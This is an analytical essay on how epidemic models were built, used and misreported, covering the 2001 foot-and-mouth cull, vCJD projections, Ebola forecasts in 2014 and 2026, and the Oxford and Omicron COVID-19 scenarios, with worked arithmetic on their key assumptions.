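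Imperial's team used a different model. In *The foot-and-mouth epidemic in Great Britain* (2001), Ferguson, Donnelly and Anderson predicted that faster slaughter would slow the epidemic, but that controlling it quickly would also require culling or vaccinating around each outbreak. They predicted that culling would be more effective than vaccination. According to The Scientist's *Mathematical predictions for foot and mouth disease*, the plan was to slaughter sick animals within 24 hours and then cull over a 1.5-kilometre area. Officials rarely met the 24-hour and 48-hour targets.

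### How many farms and animals

The 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic lasted seven months. Tildesley, Bessell and colleagues (2009), in *The role of pre-emptive culling in the control of foot-and-mouth disease*, count 2,026 infected farms, 250 suspected ones and 8,570 more where officials killed animals pre-emptively. Fewer than one in five of the culled farms had a diagnosed infection. About a third of the culled farms (3,619) were contiguous premises, and most of the rest were dangerous contacts or sheep farms within three kilometres of an infected farm in Cumbria and southwest Scotland. *Forecasting the 2001 Foot-and-Mouth Disease Epidemic in the UK* puts the losses to farming, the food chain and tourism at £6.5 billion.

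Official records list about 4.2 million animals killed for disease control, most of them sheep, and another 2.3 million killed for welfare reasons, often because movement bans had left them without feed or space. Other totals run as high as ten or eleven million, probably in part because the official records left out newborn lambs and calves.

### The critics and the modellers' defence

In the best-known attack on the modelling, the veterinary scientists Kitching, Thrusfield and Taylor (2006) wrote in *Use and abuse of mathematical models* that "unvalidated predictive models" had driven the culling policy. They called the episode a warning of how people can abuse models "in the interests of scientific opportunism".

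Critics also faulted the models' inputs. According to a review quoted by Christley and colleagues, the livestock census was out of date and nobody knew how this strain of the virus spread or which farms it had reached first. One modeller told Christley's team that the farm database could place a farm in the middle of the North Sea. According to another review, new infections peaked between 19 and 21 March, and reported cases on 26 March, the day before the contiguous cull began. The cull therefore can't have caused the initial decline, though it may have speeded it up. Even so, according to the same review, the models had shown early on that traditional methods would not prevent a very large epidemic.

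David King, the government's chief scientific adviser, told Parliament that the models had been informed by this outbreak, and cited a projection made with data up to 29 March that later cases had followed closely. The close match is decent evidence that the model could forecast, but it does little to support the cull, because infections were already falling when the modellers made the projection.

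Tildesley and colleagues, including Keeling and Mark Woolhouse, offered a more direct defence. They simulated the epidemic under different policies for neighbouring farms and counted every farm that lost its animals, whether or not the farm was infected. In the real epidemic, 10,598 farms lost their animals.

| Neighbouring farms culled | Average total, with the delays of 2001 | Average total, with the 24/48-hour target met |
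|---|---|---|
| None | 13,145 | 11,894 |
| Those at lowest risk | 11,405 | 9,495 |
| A random selection | 10,413 | 8,288 |
| All | 9,223 | 7,468 |

Contiguous culling saved about 1,700 farms on average, even when the farms to cull were badly chosen. Officials chose rather badly in 2001. They tended to pick small sheep farms, although cattle farms were at greater risk, and perhaps only a few per cent of the pre-emptively culled farms were infected. Tildesley and colleagues estimate that better targeting would have spared 1,000 to 2,000 farms. They think the cull worked anyway because it removed susceptible farms around each outbreak, much like a firebreak. In their simulations, culling neighbouring farms saves thousands of farms when an outbreak starts in Cumbria but loses one or two extra farms when it starts in Norfolk or Surrey.

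This defence is weakened by comparing policies inside the disputed model. In the table, meeting the 24-hour target without culling neighbours reduces the total by only about 10%. Speed should help little if farms spread the virus well before they report it, so the result probably depends on that assumption, which critics wanted tested.

The same group's 2008 paper had checked the model against individual farms. The model correctly predicted the final state of 92% of them, but a forecast that no farm in Britain would be affected would have been right for about 94%. Of the farms that reported infection, the model identified only 5% to 15%. Two runs of the model agreed about as poorly, so chance explains most of the misses. The model seems to have represented the general pattern of spread well, but that doesn't show what would have happened without the cull.

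### Measuring when cattle become infectious

In 2011 Charleston and colleagues tested infectiousness directly in an experiment published in *Science*. They housed an infected animal with a healthy one for eight hours, repeated this every other day with new healthy animals, and recorded which of them caught the disease. Earlier researchers had usually inferred infectiousness from virus in an animal's blood or nasal fluid, and put the infectious period at roughly three to six days. Charleston's team found that it averaged 1.7 days and began about half a day after the first signs of disease. They concluded that pre-emptive culling might be unnecessary if farmers and vets could find infected animals early and act quickly.

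This only partly undermined the argument about hidden spread. The experiment measured individual cattle, but the models required a value for whole farms. A farmer can miss the first blisters in a large herd, so several animals may have been infectious for days before the disease is reported. Sheep, which probably accounted for much of the early spread in 2001, often show mild signs or none. The firebreak argument also doesn't require farms to be infectious before they show signs.

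A newer experiment contradicts the timing. Stenfeldt, Humphreys and Arzt (2026), in *Incubation phase transmission of foot-and-mouth disease virus in cattle*, infected two heifers and moved them through four rooms, keeping them in each for 24 hours with four healthy animals. The heifers first showed signs after 96 hours. None of the animals exposed to them between 24 and 48 hours caught the virus, but all four exposed between 48 and 72 hours did, so transmission happened at least a day before any signs.

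Stenfeldt and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to the length of contact. An animal shedding little virus may not infect another in eight hours but may do so in a full day, and cattle on farms live together all the time. This is plausible, but their own evidence comes from only two infected animals and a type A strain, while the British outbreak was type O.

They also simulated outbreaks with and without transmission before signs appeared. Including it raised the average number of infected farms per outbreak by 34%, from about 8.5 to 11.3. The increase may be too large, because their model infected some of the first group in nine out of ten simulations of the experiment, but that group stayed healthy in the real one.

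Charleston's measurement weakened one argument for the contiguous cull, but the evidence doesn't settle whether the cull was right. Stenfeldt and colleagues didn't simulate culling neighbours. The measurement didn't produce an agreed replacement for the assumed number, and *Context matters*, a 2019 study of outbreak policy based on the Keeling model, still assumes a fixed time from exposure to infectiousness.

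### Why variant CJD projections covered such a wide range

Variant CJD is a fatal brain disease that people caught by eating beef products from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease. Scientists did not know how long the disease takes to appear, and they had no practical way to count those already infected. Their only data were a small number of deaths, which could mean that few people were infected or that many were and most had not yet fallen ill.

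A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose all infections happened in the same year and 100 people had died within 12 years. Suppose also that incubation periods follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve with a long right tail) with a standard deviation of 0.4 on the log scale. The number infected is then 100 divided by the share of incubation periods shorter than 12 years.

| Median incubation period | Share who have died by year 12 | People infected | Deaths by year 20 |
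|---|---|---|---|
| 12 years | 50% | 200 | 180 |
| 20 years | 10% | 1,000 | 500 |
| 30 years | 1.1% | 9,100 | 1,400 |
| 40 years | 0.13% | 77,000 | 3,200 |

All four rows fit the 100 deaths exactly. This is another identifiability problem, but here waiting helps, because the rows differ widely by year 20. (With the longest incubation periods, many infected people would die of something else first, so eventual deaths would be lower than the number infected.)

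In 2002 Ferguson and several co-authors put the 95% confidence interval for future deaths from variant CJD at 50 to 50,000 if people had been exposed to BSE only through cattle. The upper limit rose to 150,000 in the worst case they examined for BSE in sheep. These figures are from the paper's abstract, as quoted in a postscript to *So the real scandal is*, a May 2020 post on a Columbia University statistics blog.

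About 70 people in Britain died of variant CJD after the paper came out, a number inside the interval but very near the bottom. Critics usually compare these figures with the total of 177 British deaths, which includes about 100 from before the paper was published. A fairer criticism is that an interval whose top is a thousand times its bottom is hard to get wrong and gives a health minister little help in planning. But the data could not support a narrower one, and a minister deciding on precautions needed to know that tens of thousands of deaths were still possible.

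### The list of Ferguson's failed predictions

After Report 9, a list of Ferguson's supposed past failures circulated widely. The blog post reproduces a version by the columnist John Fund, in which Ferguson "predicted that up to 50,000 people would likely die" from BSE. Fund's wording omits the lower limit of 50 and, by adding "likely", presents the upper limit as the expected outcome. The blogger first asked why anyone had listened to Ferguson, then added the postscript after a reader supplied the abstract. Even a commenter who gave the full range of 50 to 50,000 cited it as one of Ferguson's "ludicrous numbers".

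The figure of 150,000 was reported less accurately. Fund applied it to the 2001 foot-and-mouth outbreak and added that there were "fewer than 200 deaths". Foot-and-mouth disease almost never infects people, and it did not cause those deaths. Both numbers evidently refer to variant CJD, so the list counts the same paper twice, once under each disease.

Fund also holds Ferguson's research responsible for the culling of eleven million animals. Imperial's team did recommend culling around infected farms, but it wasn't the only team whose models supported this. The total also includes animals on infected farms, which vets would have killed anyway, and probably millions killed for welfare reasons. The commenter who called the BSE numbers ludicrous repeats a charge by Michael Thrusfield, one of Kitching's co-authors, that Ferguson's modelling ignored the mix of species on farms. This may be fair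 to the April 2001 paper, whose abstract mentions only the pattern of contacts between farms. But in the team's next paper, *Transmission intensity and impact of control policies*, Ferguson, Donnelly and Anderson found that species mix, animal numbers and the number of separate land parcels were central to explaining regional differences.

According to the bird flu entry, Ferguson predicted in 2005 that up to 150 million people would die, and 282 had died by 2009. The same commenter quotes Ferguson giving the *Guardian* a figure closer to 200 million. He was scaling up the 40 million deaths of the 1918 influenza pandemic to a larger world population, so the figure described a pandemic as deadly as that one, and no such pandemic occurred. He also wrongly said that there were six times as many people as in 1918. There were about three and a half times as many, which would give roughly 145 million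 deaths.

For swine flu in 2009, the list compares 457 British deaths with a figure of 65,000, which Fund himself describes as a government estimate of a "reasonable worst-case scenario". Planners use such a figure to decide how many hospital beds and doses of medicine to prepare, and they expect the actual number of deaths to be lower.

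## Ebola projections in 2014 and 2026

A model small enough for a spreadsheet can depend as heavily on a few poorly known inputs as the large farm and COVID-19 models did. In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used an Excel workbook to project up to 1.4 million Ebola cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by 20 January 2015. The whole epidemic, which also affected Guinea, ended with about 28,600 reported cases. In June 2026 the CDC used another simple model to warn that an outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo could pass 20,000 cases within three months. Fewer than 6,000 cases had been confirmed by the end of that period. Both warnings were conditional, so these gaps alone do not show that the models were wrong.

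### The EbolaResponse spreadsheet

Ebola spreads through the body fluids of people who are ill with it or have died of it, so the number of people a patient infects depends on who cares for them and how their family buries them. Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues (2014) built their model, EbolaResponse, around this fact in *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*. In the model, a newly infected person incubates the virus for 6.3 days on average and is then infectious for six days, including any time before a traditional burial. The number of people they infect on each of those six days depends on where they are cared for. Without isolation, they infect 0.3 people per day, or 1.8 in total.

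| Place of care | People infected per patient | Share of Liberian patients, August 2014 | Share in the 70% scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital or Ebola treatment unit | 0.12 | 10% | 25% |
| Home or community setting with precautions and safe burial | 0.18 | 8% | 45% |
| Home without effective isolation | 1.8 | 82% | 30% |
| Average over all patients (R) | | 1.50 | 0.65 |

With R at 1.5 and roughly nine days between one infection and the next, cases double about every 16 days. This is within the 15 to 20 days that Meltzer and colleagues give for Liberia.

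The modelers adjusted the share of patients in each category, the daily risks and the number of imported cases until the model's cumulative total matched the reported one, so the agreement is not surprising. They judged the match by eye, and for Liberia they got 1,552 cases against 1,550 reported. Earlier outbreaks offered little guidance on the separate inputs. Published estimates of the number of people infected by each patient at home with precautions were 0.5 for a Congolese outbreak and 2.6 for a Ugandan one, and the spreadsheet's value of 0.18 is below both.

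### Why 70% of patients

If a share p of patients is isolated, the average number of people each patient infects is

R = p·R_isolated + (1 − p)·R_community

Setting R to 1 gives the share at which the epidemic stops growing:

p = (R_community − 1) / (R_community − R_isolated)

In the 70% scenario, the two safer settings together average 0.16 infections per patient. The threshold is then 0.8/1.64, or 49%. Isolating any share above that would eventually end the epidemic in the model, although Meltzer and colleagues wrote that ending it required about 70%. At 50% isolated, R is 0.98 and the epidemic lasts a very long time, while at 70% R is 0.65 and cases fall about as fast as they had been rising.

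The threshold is less certain than this arithmetic suggests, because even this simple model also has the identifiability problem. Case counts show that R was about 1.5, but not how much isolated and unisolated patients each contributed to it. If 40% of patients, not 18%, had already been in safer settings in August, each of the others would have had to infect an average of 2.4 people to produce the same growth. The threshold would then rise to 62%, and isolating 70% of patients would reduce R only to 0.83.

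Meltzer and colleagues also simulated a delay in expanding treatment units. New cases in the simulation peaked at 1,335 a day if the expansion began on 23 September and at 4,178 a day if it began a month later. This result depends much less on the split between settings, because cases that double every 20 days nearly triple in 30 days.

### A multiplier from one day's beds

The CDC wanted to know how many cases health ministries were missing. EbolaResponse estimated that 143 hospital beds were in use in Liberia on 28 August, while experts who knew the treatment units estimated 320. Meltzer and colleagues used this comparison to derive a multiplier of 2.5. CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2014) explains that this means another 1.5 cases went unrecorded for every reported one. They also applied the multiplier to Sierra Leone, although the bed count came only from Liberia.

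So 850,000 of the 1.4 million projected cases rest on one expert estimate for one country on one day. The paper uses a multiplier of 2.5, but 320 divided by 143 is 2.2, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. With the multiplier at 2.5, the model gave 367 beds, more than the experts had counted. At 2.2, the projection would have been about 1.2 million cases.

The modelled figure of 143 beds is also doubtful because it depends on assumed hospital stays of 4 to 12 days, which Meltzer and colleagues adapted from an outbreak in a single Ugandan district. If Liberian patients stayed twice as long, they would have filled twice as many beds, even with every case reported. The error could also be in the other direction, because full units were turning patients away and bed counts left those patients out.

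The multiplier raised the number of beds needed by the end of September from 670 to 1,700. By January 2015 the agency had consulted experts in all three countries and lowered the multiplier to 1.5 for Liberia and 2.0 for Sierra Leone and Guinea, according to CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2015).

### Why the epidemic stayed far smaller

The multiplier explains none of the gap between projected and reported cases. *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa* gives the final tally as 28,610 reported cases and 11,308 deaths. The fair comparison is with the projection of 550,000 reported cases.

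Most of the projected 550,000 cases come from compounding. Liberia and Sierra Leone had reported 2,667 cases by late August, and reaching 550,000 in 145 days takes 7.7 doublings, or one every 19 days. If cases had doubled every 25 days instead, the total would have been about 150,000. Lengthening the doubling time by six days thus changes the total more than removing the multiplier does. The model's projections were close over two weeks, at 9% too high for Liberia and 7% too low for Sierra Leone. But two weeks is less than one doubling, and Meltzer and colleagues suggested that three months might be a more appropriate limit than five.

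Their projection assumed that neither the response nor people's behaviour would change. Both did, and it is hard to say how much each contributed. EbolaResponse had projected about 23,000 reported cases in Liberia by 31 October, but the actual number was 6,525. In *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers*, Washington and Meltzer (2015) refitted the model and found that it matched the data well with 20% of patients in treatment units and 35% in safer community settings from 23 September. Moving all of these patients back to unprotected homes in the model added 9,097 cases.

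That still gives only about 15,300 of the 23,000 cases. The remaining 7,700 must have another cause, such as growth that had already slowed before 23 September. The 35% is also a fitted number, not a count of patients. Any fall in transmission, including one caused by families who stopped washing the dead, would appear in this model as more people in safer settings. The model therefore can't separate the effect of the official response from that of changes people made themselves.

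Kirsch, Moseson and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of interventions and the incidence of ebola virus disease in Liberia*, compared the timing of the interventions with the timing of the decline in cases. Weekly cases peaked in the second week of September 2014. President Obama announced a plan that included 1,700 treatment beds on 16 September, R fell below 1 on 24 September, and the CDC published its projection on 26 September. The great majority of treatment beds opened after the decline had begun. Donors had committed $806 million by the end of the year, but had paid out only $106 million in Liberia before the peak. Kirsch and colleagues credit much of the decline to changed behaviour and local leadership.

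A timeline can't show how much each of several changes in the same few weeks contributed to the decline, and some of these authors had helped run Liberia's response. But the timeline does rule out the simplest version of the CDC's defence. In *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response*, Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues write that the international community acted so that the worst projections would not come true. The later beds may well have shortened the epidemic, but they can't have started the decline in Liberia because most of them did not exist when it began.

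Other groups also assumed constant conditions. Chretien, Riley and George (2015), in *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic*, found 22 published forecasts that assumed no further measures, and 18 of them were also too high. Forecasts that included some slowing of growth had about 90% less error. Modellers could include this at the time. *Ebola cases and health system demand in Liberia* describes a model that let hospitalisation and safe burial change as the epidemic went on.

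### Fits that look more certain than they are

EbolaResponse produces a single curve. Meltzer and colleagues treated the gap between the corrected and uncorrected figures as the range of uncertainty about the true number of cases. That range accounts only for under-reporting, so its lower end, 550,000, was still about 19 times the final reported total.

Many other teams published uncertainty intervals, but *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens* (King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues, 2015) showed that a common method makes them far too narrow. The method fits a deterministic model, which has no random variation, to the running total of cases. If a clinic misses 20 cases in week three, the totals for weeks four, five and six are all 20 too low. The method treats these totals as independent evidence, although they all repeat the same error. A running total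 also smooths the data, making them appear much less noisy than they are.

King and colleagues generated artificial epidemics with a known R0, 500 at each of three noise levels, and fitted models to both the weekly new cases and the running totals. The estimates of R0 were about right on average, but when they fitted running totals, the 99% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 25% of the time. They recommend fitting weekly new cases with a model that includes chance. When they did this for Sierra Leone, the forecast range widened steadily with time, as it should.

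Their diagnosis fits the published literature. Chretien and colleagues compared 16 estimates of R0 for the three countries and found that estimates based on running totals typically had intervals about 85% narrower than those based on weekly or similar counts.

### The Bundibugyo outbreak of 2026

On 15 May 2026 the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda declared outbreaks of Bundibugyo virus disease, a type of Ebola with no approved vaccine or treatment. Zomahoun, Boyd and colleagues (2026), in *Notes from the Field*, note that the virus had caused only two earlier outbreaks, so modellers had little data to work with.

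The CDC published projections by Mooring, Koval and colleagues in its weekly report on 5 June 2026. *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus* uses a branching process, in which one person catches the virus from an animal and infects a random number of others, each of whom infects a random number in turn. An assumed R0, with a median of 2.51, sets the average number each person infects. Because the model includes chance, it avoids one of the faults that King and colleagues describe.

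To match the real outbreak, the modellers then kept only simulations that reached a chosen number of deaths by 24 May, with the first death no later than 24 April. Nobody knew how many people had actually died. Congolese authorities had reported 10 confirmed and 223 suspected deaths, so Mooring and colleagues ran the exercise for 50, 100 and 200 deaths and kept 500 simulations each time.

From 24 May, they isolated 20%, 50%, 70% or 95% of patients after an average delay of two days, and assumed that isolated patients infected nobody. The table gives results for 22 August, assuming 50 deaths. The R values are approximate because they ignore the two-day delay.

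| Share isolated | R, if R0 is 2.51 | Simulations with at least 20,000 cases | Simulations with at least 4,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0 | 65% | 69% |
| 50% | 1.3 | 17% | 22% |
| 70% | 0.75 | 1% | 3% |

With R_isolated at zero, an R0 of 2.51 gives a threshold of 1 − 1/2.51, or 60%. The threshold would be 56% if R0 were 2.27 and 65% if it were 2.82, a range that covers only the middle half of the simulations. Matching the death count barely narrowed the range of R0, because the values in the accepted simulations were nearly the same as those the modellers had put in.

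The assumed number of deaths affected the projections just as much. With 70% of patients isolated, the chance of at least 10,000 cases was 6% if 50 people had died by 24 May and 42% if 200 had. ECDC, the European Union's disease control agency, reviewed the available models and called their estimates highly uncertain, because the data were compatible with many different epidemics.

### Estimating the size of an outbreak from its travellers

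Modellers can also estimate an outbreak's size from cases that turn up elsewhere. Epistorm (2026), a modelling group at Northeastern University, counted four separate importations by 31 May, three of them to Kampala, the Ugandan capital.

Suppose one person in a thousand crosses into Uganda each day, and doctors there would detect an infected visitor at any time in a ten-day window. Each infected person then has about a 1% chance of appearing in Uganda's count, so four detected cases imply 400 infections. Chance alone makes this estimate imprecise, because an expected count from about one to ten could plausibly produce four detected cases.

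The travel assumptions can matter even more. Oxford Martin School's *Estimating the size of an Ebola outbreak* describes a study by Younjung Kim, Cathal Mills and Christl Donnelly. Border data showed that 65% of trips to Uganda from the two main affected provinces lasted less than a day and 91% lasted a week or less. Many infected visitors would have gone home before anyone detected them. If that cut the chance of detection to a quarter, the same four cases would imply 1,600 infections.

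Kim also learned from colleagues in Uganda that the confirmed patients had crossed the border to seek medical care. The usual method assumes that infection does not affect whether people travel. If sick people are more likely than others to cross, four cases imply a smaller outbreak, which is the opposite of the first correction's effect. Including both corrections substantially changed the estimated size of the outbreak and the uncertainty around it. A modeller with only passenger numbers would not have known that either correction was needed.

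### Which scenario came true

The warning of 20,000 cases depended on the 20% scenario. Jason Asher, who directs the CDC's forecasting centre, stated this condition at the press briefing, according to NPR Illinois' *CDC report* (2026). Advisory Board (2026) reported that officials called the projections planning scenarios, not forecasts. But the CDC's incident manager, Satish Pillai, said that isolation seemed to be at the lower end of the range, according to ABC News' *Ebola outbreak could exceed 20,000 cases in 3 months* (2026). Together, Asher's and Pillai's statements sound very much like a forecast. In *CDC Says the Outbreak Could Reach 20,000 Cases*, the physician Céline Gounder gave the condition in her text but headed the passage "A 65% chance".

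The World Health Organization (WHO) notice *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reported 5,794 confirmed cases and 2,786 deaths in the Democratic Republic of the Congo by 26 August, four days after the scenarios ended. A later WHO notice with the same title put the totals at 12,550 cases and 6,209 deaths by 2 December. Uganda's outbreak had ended in July with 20 cases, according to Langtree's *Bundibugyo Ebola Outbreak Updates* (2026).

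The number of confirmed cases resembles the 70% scenario, in which 94% of simulations stayed below 10,000 cases, but only 10% of those simulations reached 2,000 deaths. In the 20% scenario, about as many simulations passed 4,000 deaths as passed 20,000 cases, which suggests roughly one death for every five cases at that stage, whereas WHO counted almost one for every two. Either the disease was deadlier than the CDC had assumed, or health workers were missing many patients who survived. At one death for every five cases, 2,786 deaths would mean about 14,000 cases. Because of under-reporting, which was the reason for the 2.5 multiplier, it is uncertain whether the real outbreak was above or below 10,000 cases.

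Evidence about isolation is indirect. During the summer, WHO's representative in DR Congo, Anne Ancia, said that many patients were still arriving too late (The Standard, *Ebola could top 10,000 cases by late August without stronger response*). In mid-September, most new cases in North Kivu province still came from outside known chains of transmission (CIDRAP, *UN says it's too early to say Ebola in DR Congo has peaked*). WHO's autumn figure of 79% to 84% is the share of contacts followed up, not the share of patients isolated within two days.

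Langtree gives 3,605 confirmed cases for 30 July, which means about 570 new cases a week over the next four weeks. From then until December there were about 480 a week. Unless laboratories had reached their testing capacity, R was close to 1 for months. In the CDC's model, that corresponds to isolating about 60% of patients, which is between two of its scenarios. The actual share could equally have been lower if people also behaved more cautiously, which the model left out. So the 20% scenario probably described early June fairly well, but its conditions do not seem to have lasted the three months.

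### Why a scenario can't be scored like a forecast

The CDC's 65% is the probability of at least 20,000 cases if 20% of patients are isolated and nothing else changes. A forecast would also need a probability for each level of isolation:

P(20,000 cases) = Σ P(20,000 cases | share isolated) × P(share isolated)

Mooring and colleagues supplied the first term on the right but not the second. Someone who thought 20%, 50% and 70% equally likely would have forecast (65 + 17 + 1)/3, or about 28%, while someone certain of 20% would have forecast 65%. Both forecasts use the same model but differ in their judgement of how well the response would go.

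If the condition fails, the outcome is no evidence for or against the conditional probability, so a total below 20,000 cases does not show that the 65% was too high. Even if the condition had held, a single outbreak below 20,000 cases would have been weak evidence against the model, because 35% of the simulations also stayed below that number.

This protection can be overused, because modellers can explain every failed projection by saying that conditions changed. In 2014 the CDC used a refitted version of its model to show how much they had changed. But it is circular to infer the share of patients isolated from the case curve and then check the model against the same curve. A fairer test would be to estimate that share from hospital records of when patients fell ill and when they were admitted, put it into the June 2026 model unchanged, and compare the result with the cases that followed.

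## Severity assumptions in the Oxford and Omicron models

The Ebola modellers could not be sure how many infections there were for each death. The same uncertainty about severity was central to two British disputes over COVID-19 models. In March 2020 a group at the University of Oxford found that the UK's first deaths were compatible with 68% of the population having already caught the virus. In December 2021 government advisers published scenarios in which the Omicron variant would kill between 600 and 6,000 people a day in England at its peak, but the actual peak was about 285 deaths a day.

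### One death count, many possible epidemics

Lourenço, Paton and colleagues, in *Fundamental principles of epidemic spread highlight the immediate need*, used the SEIR model without its latent period and added an equation for deaths. If z is the share of the population infected so far, then

deaths by day t = N·ρ·θ·z(t − ψ)

N is the population, 66.87 million for the UK, and ψ is the delay between infection and death, about 17 days. ρ is the share of the population at risk of severe disease, and θ is the chance that someone with severe disease dies, about 14%. The IFR, the share of infected people who die, is therefore ρ times θ.

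The death count determines only the product of severity and infections. Lourenço and colleagues took θ, R0 and the delay from earlier studies, so a lower ρ in their model implied more past infections. They centred ρ on either 1% or 0.1%, which gives an IFR of 0.14% or 0.014%. Matching Report 9's IFR of 0.9% would require a ρ of 6.4%.

Suppose 140 people had died by 19 March, which is close to the reported UK total. Dividing by the IFR gives the number infected by 2 March:

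| Share at risk (ρ) | IFR | Infected by 2 March | Share infected by 19 March | Deaths if nobody intervenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4% | 0.9% | 16,000 | about 9% | 510,000 |
| 1% | 0.14% | 100,000 | 36% | 80,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.014% | 1,000,000 | 68% | 8,000 |

The 36% and 68% are the published results for an R0 of 2.25. (With an R0 of 2.75 and a ρ of 1%, the share is 40%.) The other figures are rough calculations. A simulation with an infectious period of 3.5 days gives 34% and 70% for the two published cases, so the 9% should be about right for this model.

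While the virus is rare, a tenfold lower ρ means ten times as many infections. By 19 March the last two rows differ by less than a factor of two, because the epidemic slows as fewer people are left to infect.

The rows have opposite implications for policy. With an R0 of 2.25, infections start to fall once 56% of people have had the virus. If 68% had already been infected, the epidemic was shrinking without a lockdown, but if 9% had, nearly all the deaths were still to come.

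### The headline and the reply

On 24 March the Financial Times reported that as much as half the British population might already have caught the virus (Ahmed, 2020). In *All models are wrong, but some are completely wrong* (RSS Data Science Section, 2020), Martin Goodson, who chaired that section of the Royal Statistical Society, accused the newspaper of choosing a value of ρ that most researchers thought highly implausible. He wanted scientists to publish a range of plausible results and identify the critical inputs, and journalists to consult other experts before publishing.

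A reader replied that the Oxford researchers were infectious disease modellers and had tested how sensitive their results were to ρ. Goodson answered that the Oxford team had told the newspaper they were happy with its report.

His description of the error is slightly off. The headline figure of half the population lies between the results for a ρ of 1% and 0.1%, so it did not depend on the most extreme value. The problem was that both values were low. Lourenço and colleagues also plotted runs with a ρ of 3% and 10%, a range that includes Report 9's severity, but their text gives no infected shares for those runs, so the lowest UK figure a reporter could find in it was 36%.

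Two days after the headline, the University of Oxford's *New research stresses the urgent need for serologic testing* (2020) set out the authors' position that the deaths fitted a small risk group with many infections and a larger risk group with few infections equally well, and that the key conclusion was the need for antibody tests. The paper's title supports this. But its abstract also makes an empirical claim, that the epidemics in both countries "have already led to the accumulation of significant levels of herd immunity".

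Other experts agreed about the tests but doubted the Oxford scenario. Sayburn's BMJ news report, *Covid-19*, quotes Mark Woolhouse calling widespread past infection "hypothesis rather than fact". Neil Ferguson told Parliament on 25 March that researchers had swabbed everybody in some Italian villages at the centre of the outbreak, and that the results were nowhere near that scenario.

### What the antibody surveys found

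An antibody survey of a random sample estimates z directly, and dividing deaths by infections then gives the IFR. The first national results for England came out in late May 2020, about two months after the Oxford paper. REACT-2, the large survey that Wood and Wit later used to date the peak in infections, found antibodies in about 6% of adults in England by mid-July. Italy's national survey that summer found them in 2.5% of people, whereas the Oxford model had estimated that 60% to 80% had been infected by 6 March.

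Six per cent of England's population is about 3.4 million people. Knock and colleagues estimated 48,600 deaths in the first wave. Excluding the 28% in care homes, which REACT-2 did not cover, leaves about 35,000. The IFR outside care homes was therefore around 1%, close to Report 9's value and seven times the IFR implied by a ρ of 1%.

Antibodies fade, and some mild infections never produce a detectable level, so the true share infected was probably higher than 6%. But for even the 36% figure to be correct, the survey would need to have missed five out of six infections.

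The number of UK deaths was enough to rule out the lower value of ρ. If only 0.1% of people were at risk and 14% of those died, COVID-19 could have killed at most about 9,400 people in the UK, but the official count passed 40,000 by June.

### What the Omicron modellers assumed

South Africa reported the Omicron variant on 24 November 2021, and England confirmed its first cases three days later. Modellers could soon see that infections were doubling every two or three days, but not how severe they were, because people go to hospital days after infection and most of the early cases were young.

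Three groups published results in mid-December. *Projected epidemiological consequences of the Omicron SARS-CoV-2 variant in England* (Barnard, Davies and colleagues, 2021) came from the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine (LSHTM). *Early Omicron Results* (Keeling, Guzman-Rincon and colleagues, 2021) presented the University of Warwick team's runs. Imperial's report, *The value of vaccine booster doses to mitigate the global impact* (Hogan, Wu and colleagues, 2021), modelled a typical high-income country instead of England.

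| | LSHTM | Warwick | Imperial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity relative to Delta, the previous variant | Same | 100%, 50%, 20% or 10% | Same |
| Immune escape | Antibodies 5.1 or 12.8 times less effective than against Delta | Past infection prevents 90% of Omicron infections | Antibodies 4.5 times less effective than against Delta |
| Protection against hospital admission after a booster | 84% to 97% | 85% | 80% after 60 days |
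| Transmissibility relative to Delta | 5–10% lower (high escape) to 30–35% higher (low escape) | 2 to 4 times as high | Higher, with R reaching 5 or 7.5 |

Booster protection of 97% leaves a vaccinated person with 3% of the original risk of hospital admission, and protection of 84% leaves 16%, about five times as much.

Hogan and colleagues called unchanged severity "a plausible worst-case scenario". They projected that, with boosters for the over-60s, deaths would peak at 70 per million people per day, which would be about 3,900 a day in a country the size of England.

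SPI-M-O, the modelling group that advised the government's scientific advisory committee, SAGE, combined results for England from LSHTM and Warwick. Its *Consensus statement on COVID-19, 15 December 2021* gives a range of 600 to 6,000 deaths a day at the peak if the government kept to "Plan B", its existing rules on home working, masks and vaccine certificates. SPI-M-O described these as scenarios, not forecasts. At a hearing of the Science and Technology Committee in March 2022, the MP Aaron Bell put the observed peak at around 285, less than half the bottom of the range.

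"The same severity as Delta", or "100% severity", could mean two things. Modellers used intrinsic severity, the risk to someone with no immunity from vaccines or past infection. Hospital data reflect realised severity, the risk to the people who catch the virus, many of whom have some protection. According to SPI-M-O's *Statement on COVID-19, 19 December 2021*, assuming equal intrinsic severity in LSHTM's model roughly halved realised severity for younger people and reduced it less for older people. In Warwick's model, the same assumption meant that about twice as many infections led to hospital admission as in the recent Delta wave, because Omicron could infect many older people whom vaccines had protected against Delta.

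### How far severity alone moved the result

Barnard and colleagues projected 24,700 deaths from December to April with low immune escape and effective boosters, and 74,800 with high escape and weak boosters. Changing either assumption separately raised deaths by 60% to 90%. All these runs assumed the same severity, which in the model changes deaths proportionally without affecting how the virus spreads. If Omicron had been assumed to be one-third as severe as Delta, the highest total would therefore have fallen to about the lowest.

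The Warwick results varied even more. The Spectator reported a run without further restrictions in which Omicron was half as severe as Delta and deaths peaked at 2,890 a day. Scaling that figure in proportion to severity gives:

| Severity relative to Delta | Peak deaths per day |
|---|---|
| 100% | about 5,800 |
| 50% | 2,890 |
| 20% | about 1,200 |
| 10% | about 580 |

So the range of severities that Warwick considered is enough by itself to produce a range like the one SPI-M-O published. (The scaling is approximate. Keeling and colleagues attributed their highest death peaks to extreme pressure on hospitals, which would add deaths in the severe scenarios.)

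But severity can't explain all of the error. This run would have produced 285 deaths a day only if Omicron's severity had been set to about 5% of Delta's, and the lowest estimate SPI-M-O had seen by 22 December was 20%.

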